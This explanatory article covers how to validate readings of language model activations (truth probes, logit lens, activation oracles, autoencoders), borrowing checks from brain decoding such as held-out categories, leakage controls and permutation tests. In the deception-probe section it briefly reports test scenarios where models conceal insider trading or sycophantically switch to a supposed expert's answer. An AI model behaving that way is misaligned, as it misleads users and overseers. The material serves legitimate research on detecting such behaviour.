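# Validating readings of language model activations with methods from brain decoding

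## How brains and language models are read

Brain decoding means predicting what a person sees, hears, imagines or tries to say from a recording of their brain activity. Neuroscientists began around 2001 by decoding choices between a few categories, and they now reconstruct images and speech. Researchers can also record the activations of language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Activations are the long lists of numbers that a model computes between receiving text and producing the next word. Machine learning researchers fit decoders to these numbers for much the same purpose. In *Probing Artificial Neural Networks*, Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky (2021) trace the method to brain studies of the early 2000s and report that several research groups carried it over to artificial networks in 2016.

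Neuroscientists had already made many of the mistakes that are possible when reading an inner state with a fitted model. A decoder can score well for reasons that have little to do with the brain, and a convincing output can come more from the software than from the recording. In the best-known case, which gave *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) its title, a standard analysis of a dead salmon's brain found apparent responses to photographs of people. Over two decades, neuroscientists developed checks against such results, many of which apply to language models, some unchanged and others only after modification.

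### Recording and decoding a brain

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) detects changes in blood oxygen. Active brain tissue uses up oxygen, and the body responds by sending more oxygen-rich blood than the tissue needs. The scanner picks up the change because haemoglobin has different magnetic properties with and without oxygen. The image is made up of small cubes called voxels, each covering a great many neurons. fMRI shows spatial detail down to millimetres, but its timing is poor because the blood response peaks seconds after the neurons fire. *Brain-computer interface* (Jain, Raveendran and colleagues, 2026) gives the delay as three to six seconds, and *Linguistics and human brain* (Zhang, Chai and colleagues, 2026) gives it as six to eight. Heartbeat and breathing also add noise.

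Electroencephalography (EEG) uses electrodes on the scalp to measure the weak electric fields that large groups of neurons produce when they fire together. The signal tracks brain activity millisecond by millisecond, but the skull and scalp blur it, so researchers can locate its source only to within centimetres. They often present the same stimulus many times and average the recordings, which cancels much of the activity unrelated to the stimulus.

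Implanted electrodes avoid the smearing. Surgeons lay strips of electrodes on the surface of the brain or insert thin ones deep into it. These electrodes record the combined activity of roughly 500,000 surrounding neurons. Jain and colleagues estimate that the signal is about a hundred times cleaner than scalp EEG. Microelectrodes inside the tissue can record single neurons, and one widely used array has 96 microelectrodes. Recordings from implants come almost entirely from patients and cover a small part of the brain, but the most practical decoders use them. *Invasive Brain–Computer Interface for Communication*, a review of implants for people who cannot speak, reports a rate of about 62 words a minute, compared with 120 to 150 in natural speech.

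Each of these instruments samples brain activity, recording either a few neurons or blurred sums over many, and the noise differs from one presentation of a stimulus to the next.

A decoding experiment combines brain recordings with a set of stimuli, a decoder and a test. *Interpreting encoding and decoding models* (Kriegeskorte and Douglas, 2019) uses the example of a person who looks at pictures of cats and dogs. Each picture evokes a pattern of responses across the voxels. The decoder is a fitted model that predicts the stimulus from the recording, in this case a linear classifier. It multiplies each voxel's response by a weight, adds up the products, and returns "cat" or "dog" depending on whether the sum passes a threshold. A fitting procedure chooses the weights that give the most correct answers on part of the data, the training data. The experimenter then tests the decoder on recordings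 left out of the fitting, because a decoder with one weight for every voxel can fit noise and reach high accuracy even on training recordings that contain no information about the pictures.

A decoder can output much more than a choice between two words. *Visual Image Reconstruction from Brain Activity via Latent Representation* (Kamitani, Tanaka and Shirakawa, 2025) describes a 2008 experiment in which Miyawaki and colleagues reconstructed whole images, each a ten-by-ten grid of patches. Such a grid has 2<sup>100</sup> possible states, too many to show anyone, so the researchers fitted many small decoders, each for one local piece of the grid, to fMRI responses to 440 random patterns. Together, these decoders reconstructed letters and geometric shapes that were not among the training patterns. More recent systems predict from brain activity the features that an artificial vision network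 computes for an image, then pass them to a generator that produces a picture.

An encoding model predicts the recordings from features of the stimulus, the reverse of what a decoder does. It measures how much of the variation in the recordings those features account for, whereas a decoder tests whether a feature can be predicted from the recordings, without accounting for the rest of the variation.

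### Activations and the tools that read them

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. At each of a series of layers, the model updates each token's vector using that vector and the vectors of earlier tokens. An activation is the vector the model computes for one token at one layer. Activations change with the input, whereas the weights, the numbers that govern the updates, stay fixed after training. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's activation into a probability for every possible next token.

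Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, has 32 layers, and each activation consists of 4,096 numbers. If each word and the full stop count as one token, the sentence "The city of Paris is in France." has eight tokens and produces 256 activations across the layers, or about a million numbers.

Almost every part of a brain decoding experiment has a counterpart in a language model. In *Decoding Probing*, He, Chen and colleagues (2024) explicitly treated the model as the brain and its activations as the recordings. Their stimuli were pairs of sentences such as "The cats annoy Tim" and "The cats annoys Tim", with 1,000 pairs for each of 67 grammatical contrasts. For each of GPT-2 XL's 48 layers, they fitted a classifier to tell grammatical from ungrammatical sentences using the activation at the last token, then tested it on sentences not used in the fitting. For contrasts on which a simple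 average of word vectors did not already do very well, grammaticality became readable over roughly the first third of the layers.

Machine learning researchers call such a decoder a probe. Ivanova and colleagues use the word for fitted models in both directions, but in practice nearly all probes predict a label or a number from activations, and most are small and linear. The running example here is a probe for whether a statement is true. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and three other models simple statements about cities, five harder variations on them, and sums such as "37 + 15 = 52". They recorded the activation at the closing full stop, the one position that comes after the whole statement and can therefore draw on all of it. For each layer they fitted

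$$p(\text{true}) = \sigma\big(w \cdot (h - \mu)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}},$$

where $h$ is the activation, $\mu$ the average activation over the training statements, and $w$ a list of 4,096 fitted weights. The function $\sigma$ squeezes the weighted sum into the range from 0 to 1. Geometrically, $w$ is a direction in the space of activations, and the probe measures how far an activation lies along it. Hence the name "truth direction".

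Other readers, such as the logit lens, produce words. The logit lens needs no training. It takes an activation from an intermediate layer, applies the conversion that the model normally applies after its last layer, and lists the most likely tokens. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026), for example, keeps the top 30. Someone still has to interpret the list of single tokens.

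An Activation Oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about activations (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025, *Activation Oracles*). The user writes a prompt that contains a placeholder and a question, such as "Is this statement true?". The software rescales the activation and adds it to the oracle's own vector at the placeholder, and the oracle then generates an answer as it would to any other prompt. The training questions had known answers and covered hidden instructions, properties of a text, and the words just before or after the activation.

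*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced natural language autoencoders, which pair two models. The first describes an activation in English, and the second rebuilds the activation from that description alone. Training favours descriptions that let the second model closely match the original activation. The first model and the Activation Oracle are both verbalizers, which are language models that turn another model's activation into a description or an answer in ordinary language.

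For the activation at the full stop after "The city of Paris is in France", the probe returns a number, the logit lens returns a list of tokens, the oracle returns an answer to the user's question, and the autoencoder returns a short passage of prose.

### Four claims that a reading may support

Suppose that the truth probe works, and separates true from false statements almost perfectly on a fresh set. Researchers have drawn conclusions of very different strength from results like this one:

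1. The information is present in the activation.
2. The information is easy to read out.
3. The model computed something beyond its input.
4. The model uses the information.

Decoding most directly supports claims that information is present. Kriegeskorte and Douglas point out that if a decoder succeeds reliably on test data, the recorded region must contain information about whatever the decoder predicts. But the presence of information is weak evidence about what a region does. In a chain of processing stages, each of which receives only the output of the one before, no later stage can contain more information about the stimulus than an earlier one. A sufficiently powerful decoder could therefore find at the start of the chain anything that a decoder finds later. Neuroscientists call this problem "decoding from the retina". A good enough decoder could name the objects in view from the eye's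 signals, but that would not show that the eye recognises objects. In the same sense, the truth of "The city of Paris is in France" is already present in the sentence, because a decoder with a built-in atlas could determine it from the words alone.

This is one reason to prefer simple decoders. A linear probe only computes a weighted sum, which a single later neuron could also compute, so neuroscientists sometimes call linearly decodable information "explicit". How early truth becomes explicit depends on the statement. Poulis and colleagues found near-perfect probes in the early to middle layers for simple statements about cities, but only in much later layers for arithmetic. Restricting probes to linear ones is still a convention. Ivanova and colleagues object that most steps between a language model's layers are nonlinear, so a linear probe is an imperfect measure of what the rest of the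 model can extract.

Easy readout also doesn't establish which property a probe measures. Poulis and colleagues applied probes fitted to plain statements to negated ones, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia." Their score is 1 when every true statement ranks above every false one, 0.5 for guessing, and 0 when every false statement ranks above every true one. In layers 4 to 10, the probes scored almost perfectly on plain statements and close to 0 on negated ones. A probe that tracked whether the city belongs to the country, regardless of the "not", would produce this pattern. From the middle layers on, the same kind of probe also ranked negated statements correctly. A researcher who tested only plain statements at layer 5 would therefore have seen an excellent score but misidentified what the probe measured.

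To show that a model computed something, researchers need to compare what a probe can decode from its activations with what can be decoded from the input. A probe for whether a sentence contains the word "France" would reveal little about the model, because the word is in the text. Truth is a better candidate, because the statement does not supply the geography needed to judge it. Wording can still help predict the labels, for instance if the false statements in a dataset mention certain countries more often. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) measures that risk for the truth datasets that Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark released in 2023. On most of them, a decoder that received only the words and short word sequences of each statement scored close to chance. In one transfer test, the decoder was trained on statements about cities and tested on negated statements about Spanish–English translation. It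 reached an accuracy of 0.50, while the published probes on two sizes of Llama 2 reached 0.96 and 0.99. Wording alone cannot explain that gap, and the natural explanation is that the probes drew on knowledge in the model. Few probing results come with such a comparison, though, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists inferring "the network computes it" from "linearly decodable" as one of the field's persistent errors.

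A probe can decode information that the model does not use. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) distinguishes what an observer can find in activations from what has a causal role in the output. Ivanova and colleagues cite an experiment in which probes could decode a property that the experimenters had inserted at random into half of the inputs, which suggests that decodable information need not matter to the task. Showing that the model uses the information requires intervening on it. In animals, neuroscientists can switch selected neurons on or off with light, a technique called optogenetics. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) compares this to activation patching, in which researchers replace an activation and observe what happens to the model's output. For the truth probe, the corresponding experiment is to shift an activation along $w$ and see whether the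 model begins to treat a false statement as true. Even a positive result would not establish the mechanism, because damaging information at an early layer can disrupt a computation several layers later.

These claims get bolder down the list, but a later claim does not always imply the earlier ones. A model may use information in a format that no linear probe detects. It may also use the word "France" without having computed it.

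Verbalizers make the claims harder to distinguish, because English descriptions of inner states use words for belief and intention. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an introduction to the method for general readers, describes turning Claude's "thoughts" into text. Readers will naturally take a thought to be something the model acts on, but a description can help to rebuild an activation without establishing that the model acts on what is described.

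### Where models differ from brains

How far anyone can test these claims depends on what the experimenter can do to the system, and a language model permits far more than a brain. *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), a short essay by a researcher on artificial networks, lists several of the advantages. Five differences decide which of the neuroscientists' checks carry over:

- **Complete recording.** Software can copy every activation at every layer, without recording noise.
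- **Unlimited repetition.** A model does not tire or change between runs, and for a fixed input its activations are deterministic, as *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) notes for a simple network.
- **Randomized networks.** Researchers can cheaply build a network with the same architecture and random weights in place of the trained ones.
- **Editing.** Researchers can delete, replace or adjust any activation or weight and run the model again.
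- **Known input.** The experimenter has every token that could have influenced an activation, whereas a person in a scanner also brings memories and a wandering attention.

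## Choosing test items that the training data do not give away

Researchers who test a decoder on recordings left out of the fitting must still decide how different the test items should be from the training items. A neuroscientist can hold out new trials (fresh recordings of the same pictures), new pictures, whole categories of pictures, a dataset from another laboratory, or new people. The more the test data differ from the training data, the fewer ways a decoder has to score well by relying on its training data, and the broader the claim that a good score supports.

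### From new trials to new people

Most early fMRI decoders could only name stimuli or categories for which the experimenters already had recordings. Kay, Naselaris and colleagues (2008), in *Identifying natural images from human brain activity*, set out to identify photographs that were new to the decoder. Two people looked at 1,750 photographs while the scanner recorded from the early visual areas of the brain. The researchers used these recordings to fit an encoding model for each voxel, which described the part of the visual field, the orientations and the fineness of detail that the voxel responded to. They then recorded responses to 120 new photographs and used the models to predict the voxel pattern each photograph should evoke. For each measured response, they picked the photograph whose predicted pattern correlated best with it.

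The method picked the right photograph 110 times out of 120 for one person and 86 times for the other. Guessing would get one right on average. With 1,000 candidates, accuracy for the first person was still 82%. These figures come from responses averaged over 13 presentations. With single presentations and 120 candidates, accuracy fell to 51% and 32%. Two months later, the method identified 99 of another 120 new photographs for the first person.

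Kay and colleagues also tested a simpler explanation, that the voxels merely reveal where in the picture there is something to see. A model that used only the location and size of each voxel's receptive field did much worse. By extrapolation, its accuracy would fall to 10% with about 126,000 candidates, compared with about three billion for the full model. The remaining errors tended to be between photographs that looked alike, so the difficulty of such a test depends on how similar the candidates are as well as how many there are.

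Tests on new people are rarer. *Mapping Brains with Language Models* (Karamolegkou, Abdou and Søgaard, 2023) describes one by Pascual and colleagues, who decoded language from the scans of people whose data were not used to fit the decoder.

For a language model, both ends of this scale change. A new trial tests nothing, because the same input produces the same activation and the "held-out" item would be a copy of a training item. The counterpart of a new person is a new model, but a probe's weights can't be used on a new model unchanged, because the 500th number in one model's activation has no particular relation to the 500th number in another's. Researchers therefore usually refit the probe on each model, which tests whether the method works again but not whether the fitted probe transfers. The three levels in between apply directly to language models, and the best-documented failures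 in brain decoding happened at those levels.

### Reconstructions that relied on familiar pictures

In 2023, two groups published realistic reconstructions of photographs that people had viewed in a brain scanner. Takagi and Nishimoto's method and Ozcelik and VanRullen's Brain-Diffuser both use linear regression to predict features from brain activity, then pass those features to an image generator. Some of these features come from CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions. Both groups used the Natural Scenes Dataset, which has up to 30,000 recordings per person, and tested on photographs absent from the training set.

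Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity*, largely reproduced these results, then applied the methods to a second dataset whose test pictures come from categories absent from its training pictures. The quality of the reconstructions dropped sharply. When the person had looked at a simple geometric shape, the methods produced a realistic picture of something else. An older method, iCNN, gave faithful results on both datasets. Both iCNN and the second dataset come from the laboratory of Yukiyasu Kamitani, the study's senior author, and the second dataset is smaller than the first, so this comparison alone would not be conclusive.

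The researchers therefore mapped the caption features of the original dataset and found about 40 clusters, most of which could be described by a single word such as "airplane", "giraffe" or "tennis". The same clusters contained both training and test photographs. Although the test photographs were new, the training set usually included photographs with much the same content and layout.

Three further tests showed how much the methods relied on this overlap. The first measured how often the predicted features resembled those of the actual test picture more than those of any of the 8,859 training pictures. The success rate was close to 0% for the CLIP features and moderate for the features used by iCNN.

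In the second test, Shirakawa and colleagues removed a whole cluster from the training data, such as all the skiing pictures, and then predicted features for pictures from that cluster. To rule out the amount of data as an explanation, they compared the results with those from a training set of equal size that still included the cluster. Without the cluster, the predictions shifted to other clusters, and often none matched the correct one.

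Yet on these same predictions, a popular measure remained above chance. Pairwise identification asks whether a prediction is closer to the true picture than to one other test picture, and averages over all such pairs. A prediction for a skiing picture may land among the surfing pictures and still be closer to skiing than to giraffes. Shirakawa and colleagues worked out how high this score can go when a decoder captures nothing but the category. With $k$ equally common categories, and a probability $q$ of choosing correctly between pictures from different categories, the expected accuracy is

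$$\text{Acc} = \frac{1}{k}\cdot 0.5 + \left(1-\frac{1}{k}\right) q .$$

A decoder that separates two categories perfectly, but cannot tell apart pictures within the same category, reaches 75% pairwise accuracy. With 40 categories, it reaches almost 99%. Karamolegkou and colleagues report a similar pattern in language decoding, where a reanalysis with several measures gave positive results only on the pairwise one.

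The third test used brain data with nothing in it. Takagi and Nishimoto had generated five images per test picture and shown the one most similar to the picture the person had seen. Shirakawa and colleagues shuffled each voxel's values across the test pictures, independently of every other voxel, which destroys any relation between the recording and the picture. With the same best-of-five selection, they still obtained convincing images. The selection step uses the right answer, and when a system can produce only a few dozen kinds of picture, five attempts will often include a decent match. (Brain-Diffuser's results did not involve this selection.)

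Shirakawa and colleagues also tested the generator on its own by giving it a picture's true features instead of features predicted from brain activity. This shows the best result the method could achieve with perfect decoding. iCNN's images closely resembled the originals. The caption-based methods produced pictures with the right subject but a different appearance, so even perfect decoding would not have recovered what the person saw. The researchers conclude that the realistic reconstructions came largely from a mixture of classification into familiar categories and details made up by the generator.

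### Why predictions fall back on the training set

The failure on new categories has a simple mathematical cause, which Shirakawa and colleagues call output dimension collapse. Suppose a regression predicts a list of features $y$ from a brain recording $x$. Stack the $n$ training recordings as the rows of a matrix $X$ and the corresponding feature lists as the rows of $Y$. Ridge regression, the usual method, penalises large weights by an amount $\lambda$. Its prediction for a new recording is

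$$\hat{y} = Y^{\top} m = \sum_{i=1}^{n} m_i\, y_i , \qquad m = X\,(X^{\top}X + \lambda I)^{-1} x ,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. The new recording affects only the coefficients $m_i$. Whatever the brain does, the output is a weighted sum of the feature lists in the training set. If these all describe giraffes, airplanes and tennis matches, the prediction for a skiing picture must be some blend of giraffe, airplane and tennis.

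Clusters make the problem worse, but Otsuka, Nagano and Kamitani (2025), in *Overcoming Output Dimension Collapse*, showed that a small training set is enough to cause it. When there are fewer training items than features, the weighted sums cannot reach every possible feature list. The prediction error then splits into two parts:

$$\|\hat{y}-y\|^2 = \|\hat{y}-y^{*}\|^2 + \|y^{*}-y\|^2 ,$$

where $y$ is the true feature list and $y^{*}$ is the closest point to it that any weighted sum of training targets can reach. No brain recording, however clean, can reduce the second part. It can also be calculated without any brain data, so researchers can find out before an experiment how well their stimuli cover the test items. Otsuka and colleagues did so for a training set of 1,200 photographs and found that most of the actual prediction error was of this unavoidable kind. Cutting the set to 600,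 300 and 150 photographs made it larger still.

Training data need variety, and adding more of the same sort does not help much. In simulations, Shirakawa and colleagues kept the number of training items fixed and varied only the number of clusters. When trained on few clusters, the regression never recognised items from new clusters, but with enough clusters it recognised them as reliably as items from the old ones. The number of clusters needed grew only in proportion to the number of feature dimensions. A training set therefore has to vary in every relevant direction, but it need not contain every combination. Giving each output its own small set of voxels, as the 2008 reconstructions of ten-by-ten grids did, also loosens the constraint, because the formula assumes that all outputs share the same inputs.

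The derivation doesn't depend on the data coming from brains, so it also applies to regressions on activations. A ridge regression fitted on 1,000 sentences to predict all 4,096 numbers of an activation from sentence features can only predict weighted sums of those 1,000 activations. A truth probe avoids this problem because it outputs a single number, but it has a related one. If its training set has too little variety, it is unclear what the probe has learned.

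### Neighbouring items in a recording

Test items can also resemble training items because the two were recorded close together. In *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024) examined this problem in studies that predict brain recordings from a language model's activations. Researchers have taken high scores in such studies as a sign that the model and the brain process language alike. In the dataset they focused on, people read passages of three or four sentences, with one fMRI scan after each sentence. Earlier studies had randomly assigned sentences to the training and test sets, so the second sentence of a passage might be used for training and the third for testing. The scans for those two sentences resemble each other simply because they were recorded close together.

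To measure the effect, Feghhi and colleagues built a set of features with no linguistic content. They gave each sentence a list of numbers similar to those of its neighbours in the same passage and unrelated to those of sentences in other passages. On the random splits, these features predicted the brain recordings better than the activations of GPT2-XL did, the best-scoring language model in earlier work. The features also accounted for 82% of what GPT2-XL explained in one experiment and 63% in the other.

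Keeping whole passages together, called a contiguous split, changed which layers of GPT2-XL predicted the brain best, as well as the size of the scores. The early and late layers did best on random splits, while the middle layers did best on contiguous splits. Across layers, the two sets of scores were strongly negatively correlated (−0.93 and −0.76), so a study with random splits would have reached nearly the opposite conclusion about which layers are most brain-like. In another dataset, where people listened to stories, the meaningless features explained over a hundred times as much variance as GPT2-XL on random splits. On contiguous splits of that dataset, GPT2-XL did no better than a constant guess.

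But a good split removes only clues specific to the training items. Earlier studies had found that even untrained language models predict brain recordings, and some researchers suggested that the architecture itself is brain-like. Feghhi and colleagues traced this result to sentence length and position in the passage. They had summed the activations of all the tokens in a sentence, and in an untrained network each token contributes a slightly positive average, so the sum grows with length. The network also adds a fixed vector for each position in the text, which makes sentences at the same position resemble one another. Together, length and position accounted for 98% and 100% of the untrained model's predictive success on contiguous splits. Choosing different test passages would not have prevented this, because every passage has a first sentence and long sentences occur everywhere. When clues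 recur throughout the data like this, the score they produce has to be measured and used as a baseline.

*Do Language Models Align with Brains?* (Jia, 2026) later reanalysed three other datasets with stricter controls, which included random features with the same similarity between neighbours. Language model features passed in none of the 414 comparisons, although they had beaten a simpler baseline in 196. Each comparison relied on few independent recordings, so the reanalysis is better evidence of how easily a weak control lets a result through than it is about language models in general.

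### How activations leak

Activations are even more prone to this problem than brain scans. The activation at each token draws on all the earlier tokens, so two tokens from the same document share most of their context. The result for random splits is direct evidence of this. Features that only marked the passage accounted for most of GPT2-XL's score, which could not have happened unless GPT2-XL's activations also contained information identifying the passage.

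Suppose a researcher labels each of 200 documents by tossing a coin, records thousands of activations from each, and splits the activations at random into training and test sets. The labels are unrelated to the documents' content, but a linear probe with 4,096 weights can sort 200 well-separated groups in any way. If the activations from each document lie close together, the probe will label the test activations almost perfectly, because it has learned which document they come from. When whole documents are held out instead, accuracy drops to chance, 50%.

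Questions with several answers pose the same risk. In *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect whether a model's own answer to a quiz question is correct. They sampled 32 answers per question, which yielded between 643,000 and 1.2 million training examples, depending on the model, from only 20,000 questions. They split the data by question, so no question had answers on both sides of the split. In the test sets, they also kept at most one correct and one wrong answer per question, which stops a few questions from dominating the score.

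A shared template can also give away the test items. Every item in the main city dataset has the form "The city of X is in Y", so testing a probe on new cities can't show whether it depends on that wording. Such a test can miss serious failures, like that of the early-layer truth probes described above, which ranked negated statements almost exactly backwards. Poulis and colleagues looked for the cause by separating two directions in the activations. A general direction separates true from false statements whether or not they contain "not", while along the other the order flips when "not" appears. Both directions give the right answer on statements without "not", so nothing in the training data favours the general one. At layer 7 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the direction that flips accounted for about 38% of the variation related to truth, and the general direction for about 10%. By layer 12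 each accounted for about 33%, and after that the general direction accounted for more.

### Truth and deception probes on unfamiliar datasets

Researchers have known about the weakness with negation for several years, and *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) cites it as a reason to rank transfer to new data above scores on familiar data. Researchers still disagree about how well probes transfer.

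Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) report the most pessimistic results in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*. They fitted linear probes for the correctness of a model's answers on seven datasets and tested each probe on the other six. Probes transferred among three sets of general-knowledge questions, but not to or from biology and mathematics. Performance also dropped substantially when they trained a probe on six datasets together and tested it on the seventh. In plots, the activations form separate clusters for most tasks, and the difference between right and wrong answers is small by comparison, which may explain the poor transfer. These clusters resemble those in the photograph data, except that they are in the recordings rather than in the targets.

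Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) report more mixed results in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*. They wrote or adapted true and false statements of five kinds (definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics). In Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a probe trained on any one kind worked well on the other four. It also transferred to some existing tests in which a model deceives in pursuit of a goal, for example by concealing insider trading.

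These probes scored about 0.55 on two kinds of lying, where guessing scores 0.5. For the first, sycophancy, the researchers asked the model a science question, asked it again after a supposed expert had stated a different answer, and counted a switch to the expert's answer as a lie. For the second, the prompt told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. The user then expects falsehoods, so the researchers labelled the true statements as lies. A probe that tracked truth would rank the statements backwards on these items and score near 0, so a score around 0.55 does not suggest that the probes read either truth or honesty.

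A probe trained on all the domains together did well on every one of them, including the two difficult ones. Ying and colleagues infer that a general truth direction exists and that training on a single domain fails to find it. This is compatible with the failures that Azizian and colleagues report, because the joint probe had training examples from every domain it was tested on, and only the individual items were new. The test with a whole domain held out is the relevant one for catching a form of deception that nobody has yet labelled, and the probes did poorly on it.

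Probes trained on other data can even outperform probes trained on the target dataset. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), probes fitted to simple factual statements generally did better on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, than probes fitted to 70% of the MMLU questions and tested on the rest. Having clean training items may therefore matter more than having items that resemble the test questions.

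Bhandari and colleagues offer some support for this. Correct and wrong answers often differ in length or phrasing, and a probe can exploit these differences. To prevent this, the researchers added the word "True" or "False" after each answer and trained the probe to detect whether that word was right. Every answer appeared equally often with each label, so its length or style alone could not show whether the label was right. They used only questions from the quiz dataset TriviaQA to train small nonlinear probes and choose the layer. The table gives the probes' scores on new TriviaQA questions and on two other datasets.

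| Model | Probe's target | TriviaQA | HaluEval | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2b-it | Is the answer correct? | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| Gemma-2-2b-it | Is the added word right? | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Is the answer correct? | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Is the added word right? | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Is the answer correct? | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.59 |
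| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Is the added word right? | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.57 |

On two of the three models, the conventional probe won on TriviaQA and lost on both unfamiliar datasets. For those models, a choice based on TriviaQA alone would have favored the method that did worse on unfamiliar data. Length and phrasing plausibly explain the reversal, but this is not yet established because the two kinds of probe also read activations at different tokens. Even the better probes are far from reliable on new data, scoring 0.57 to 0.74.

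### Text that the model has already met

The test items may have been in a language model's pretraining data, a problem with no close parallel in brain decoding. People in a scanner have past experience too, but an experimenter can take photographs that nobody has seen. Shirakawa and colleagues raise a milder version of the concern. Image networks such as CLIP were trained on pictures from the internet, which probably include the public collection used in the Natural Scenes Dataset. That exposure affects the decoder but not the brain. With language models, exposure affects the system under study, and a verbalizer will usually have been trained on much of the same text as well.

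True sentences appear in print more often than false ones. A model's training data probably contain "Paris is in France" thousands of times and "Paris is in Australia" hardly ever. A probe that measured how familiar a sentence is to the model would therefore appear to detect truth. Testing the probe on held-out cities, templates or datasets does not reveal this error if the true statements in the test set are also the more familiar ones.

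Shirakawa and colleagues recommend test pictures that are not available online. This works only partly for facts, because a model cannot judge a fact that was not in its training data, so only the wording can be new. It is easier to find new items in arithmetic. Neither "48,213 + 7,906 = 56,119" nor the same sum with a wrong total is likely to be in the training text, so familiarity does little to help tell them apart. Popular misconceptions test the opposite case, in which a statement is familiar but false.

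### Splits for the truth probe

Suppose a researcher wants to claim that a probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct reads whether statements are true, and starts from the city statements. The researcher should first divide the cities and countries, rather than the sentences, between training, validation and test sets. Otherwise "The city of Paris is in France" could end up in one set and its negation in another. Sentences that combine two cities should be written after this division, with both cities taken from the same set. Within each set, every country should appear equally often in true and false statements.

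The researcher uses the validation set to choose the layer. The set needs negated statements as well as plain ones, because plain statements alone do not distinguish the early layers from the middle ones. Once negation has guided the choice of layer, it no longer counts as an unfamiliar sentence form, so the test of unfamiliar forms has to use others. The same holds for every decision the researcher makes after looking at a score.

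The test sets then go from near to far:

| Test set | What is new | What a large drop would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Plain and negated statements about unseen cities and countries | The names | The probe relies on particular places |
| Two-city statements and rewordings | The sentence form | It relies on the template |
| Translations, sums and popular misconceptions | The subject, and how familiar the truth is | It relies on geography or familiarity |
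| The model's own answers to quiz questions | Who wrote the text | It does not detect the model's own errors |
| Sycophantic answers | The reason for the falsehood | It is not a lie detector |

A drop in accuracy is hard to interpret without a comparison. The truth of sums becomes readable only in later layers, so a probe from a middle layer may fail on them because the model has not yet computed the answer. To check, the researcher can fit a second probe to sums at the same layer. If the second probe succeeds, the first had learned something narrower than truth. If it also fails, the information was not linearly readable at that layer.

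Error bars should be calculated over the same units used to split the data. A thousand test statements about 50 cities are closer to 50 independent observations than to a thousand. For the claim that a probe works on new datasets, each dataset is one observation, and most of the studies above have fewer than ten.

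## Testing a score against chance and against untrained networks

Even on well-chosen test items, a score means little without a baseline. Researchers get one by running a null, a version of the experiment in which the claimed effect cannot be present, and measuring its score. Neuroscientists usually build a null by shuffling labels. Researchers who study language models can do the same, and they can also repeat the whole analysis on an untrained network.

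### The permutation test

Suppose a truth probe labels 116 of 200 held-out statements correctly, which is 58%. To find out how often luck would do as well, a researcher takes these steps:

1. Shuffle the labels "true" and "false" among the statements. This keeps the proportions of the labels but breaks any link with the activations.
2. Fit the probe again from scratch on the shuffled labels.
3. Score the new probe in the same way as the real one.
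4. Repeat many times, and count the shuffles that match or beat the real score.

If $b$ of $B$ shuffles match or beat the real score, then

$$p = \frac{1+b}{1+B}.$$

With 13 of 999 shuffles reaching 58% or more, $p$ is 14/1,000, or 0.014. Researchers conventionally call a result significant when $p$ is below 0.05. If no shuffle had reached 58%, $p$ would be 0.001 rather than zero, because the formula counts the real labelling as one of the 1,000 arrangements. This correction keeps the rate of false alarms at or below the chosen threshold for any number of shuffles. Running more shuffles only makes smaller values of $p$ possible.

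Refitting is the step that takes the most computation, but it matters whenever the researcher has made choices during the analysis. Someone who tried several layers and kept the best one has to search the same layers after every shuffle. Otherwise, the real score has an advantage that the shuffled scores lack. *Advancing EEG-based assessment of consciousness and cognition in prolonged disorders of consciousness*, for example, repeated its entire six-part cross-validation for each of 100 shuffles.

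Theoretical chance is 50% for two equally common labels, but guessing can score well above that on a small test set. Someone who guesses on 20 items gets at least 14 right, or 70%, about 6% of the time. *Promises, Pitfalls, and Basic Guidelines for Applying Machine Learning Classifiers* cites simulations in which classifiers reached 70% on small datasets whose labels carried no information. With 80 items, accuracy has to exceed 58.75% to be significant at 0.05, according to *From pronounced to imagined*, a study of speech decoding from EEG. With 200 items, the threshold is 56%. Chance also changes when the labels are unequal. If 70% of the statements are true, a probe that always answers "true" scores 70%. The permutation test accounts for both problems because every shuffle has the same number of items and the same mix of labels.

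### Shuffling whole blocks

The test assumes that the labels could have been arranged in any order. This assumption fails when items come in groups, as in the earlier example of documents labelled by a coin toss, where a probe scored almost perfectly by recognising documents from its training set. Shuffling labels among individual activations gives activations from the same document different labels, so recognising the document no longer helps. The shuffled scores fall to about 50% and $p$ comes out at its minimum, a highly significant result for labels that were assigned at random. Shuffling labels among whole documents avoids this error, because the probe can still use the documents it recognises and the shuffled scores are as high as the real one.

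This kind of shuffle is still needed when whole documents are held out, even though holding them out removes the inflated score. Suppose 40 held-out documents supply 8,000 activations, and the probe tends to give every activation in a document the same answer. Chance accuracy then has a standard deviation of about 8 percentage points, the same as for 40 guesses. Shuffling individual activations would give a standard deviation of about half a point, so an accuracy of 60%, which could plausibly arise by chance, would look like overwhelming evidence.

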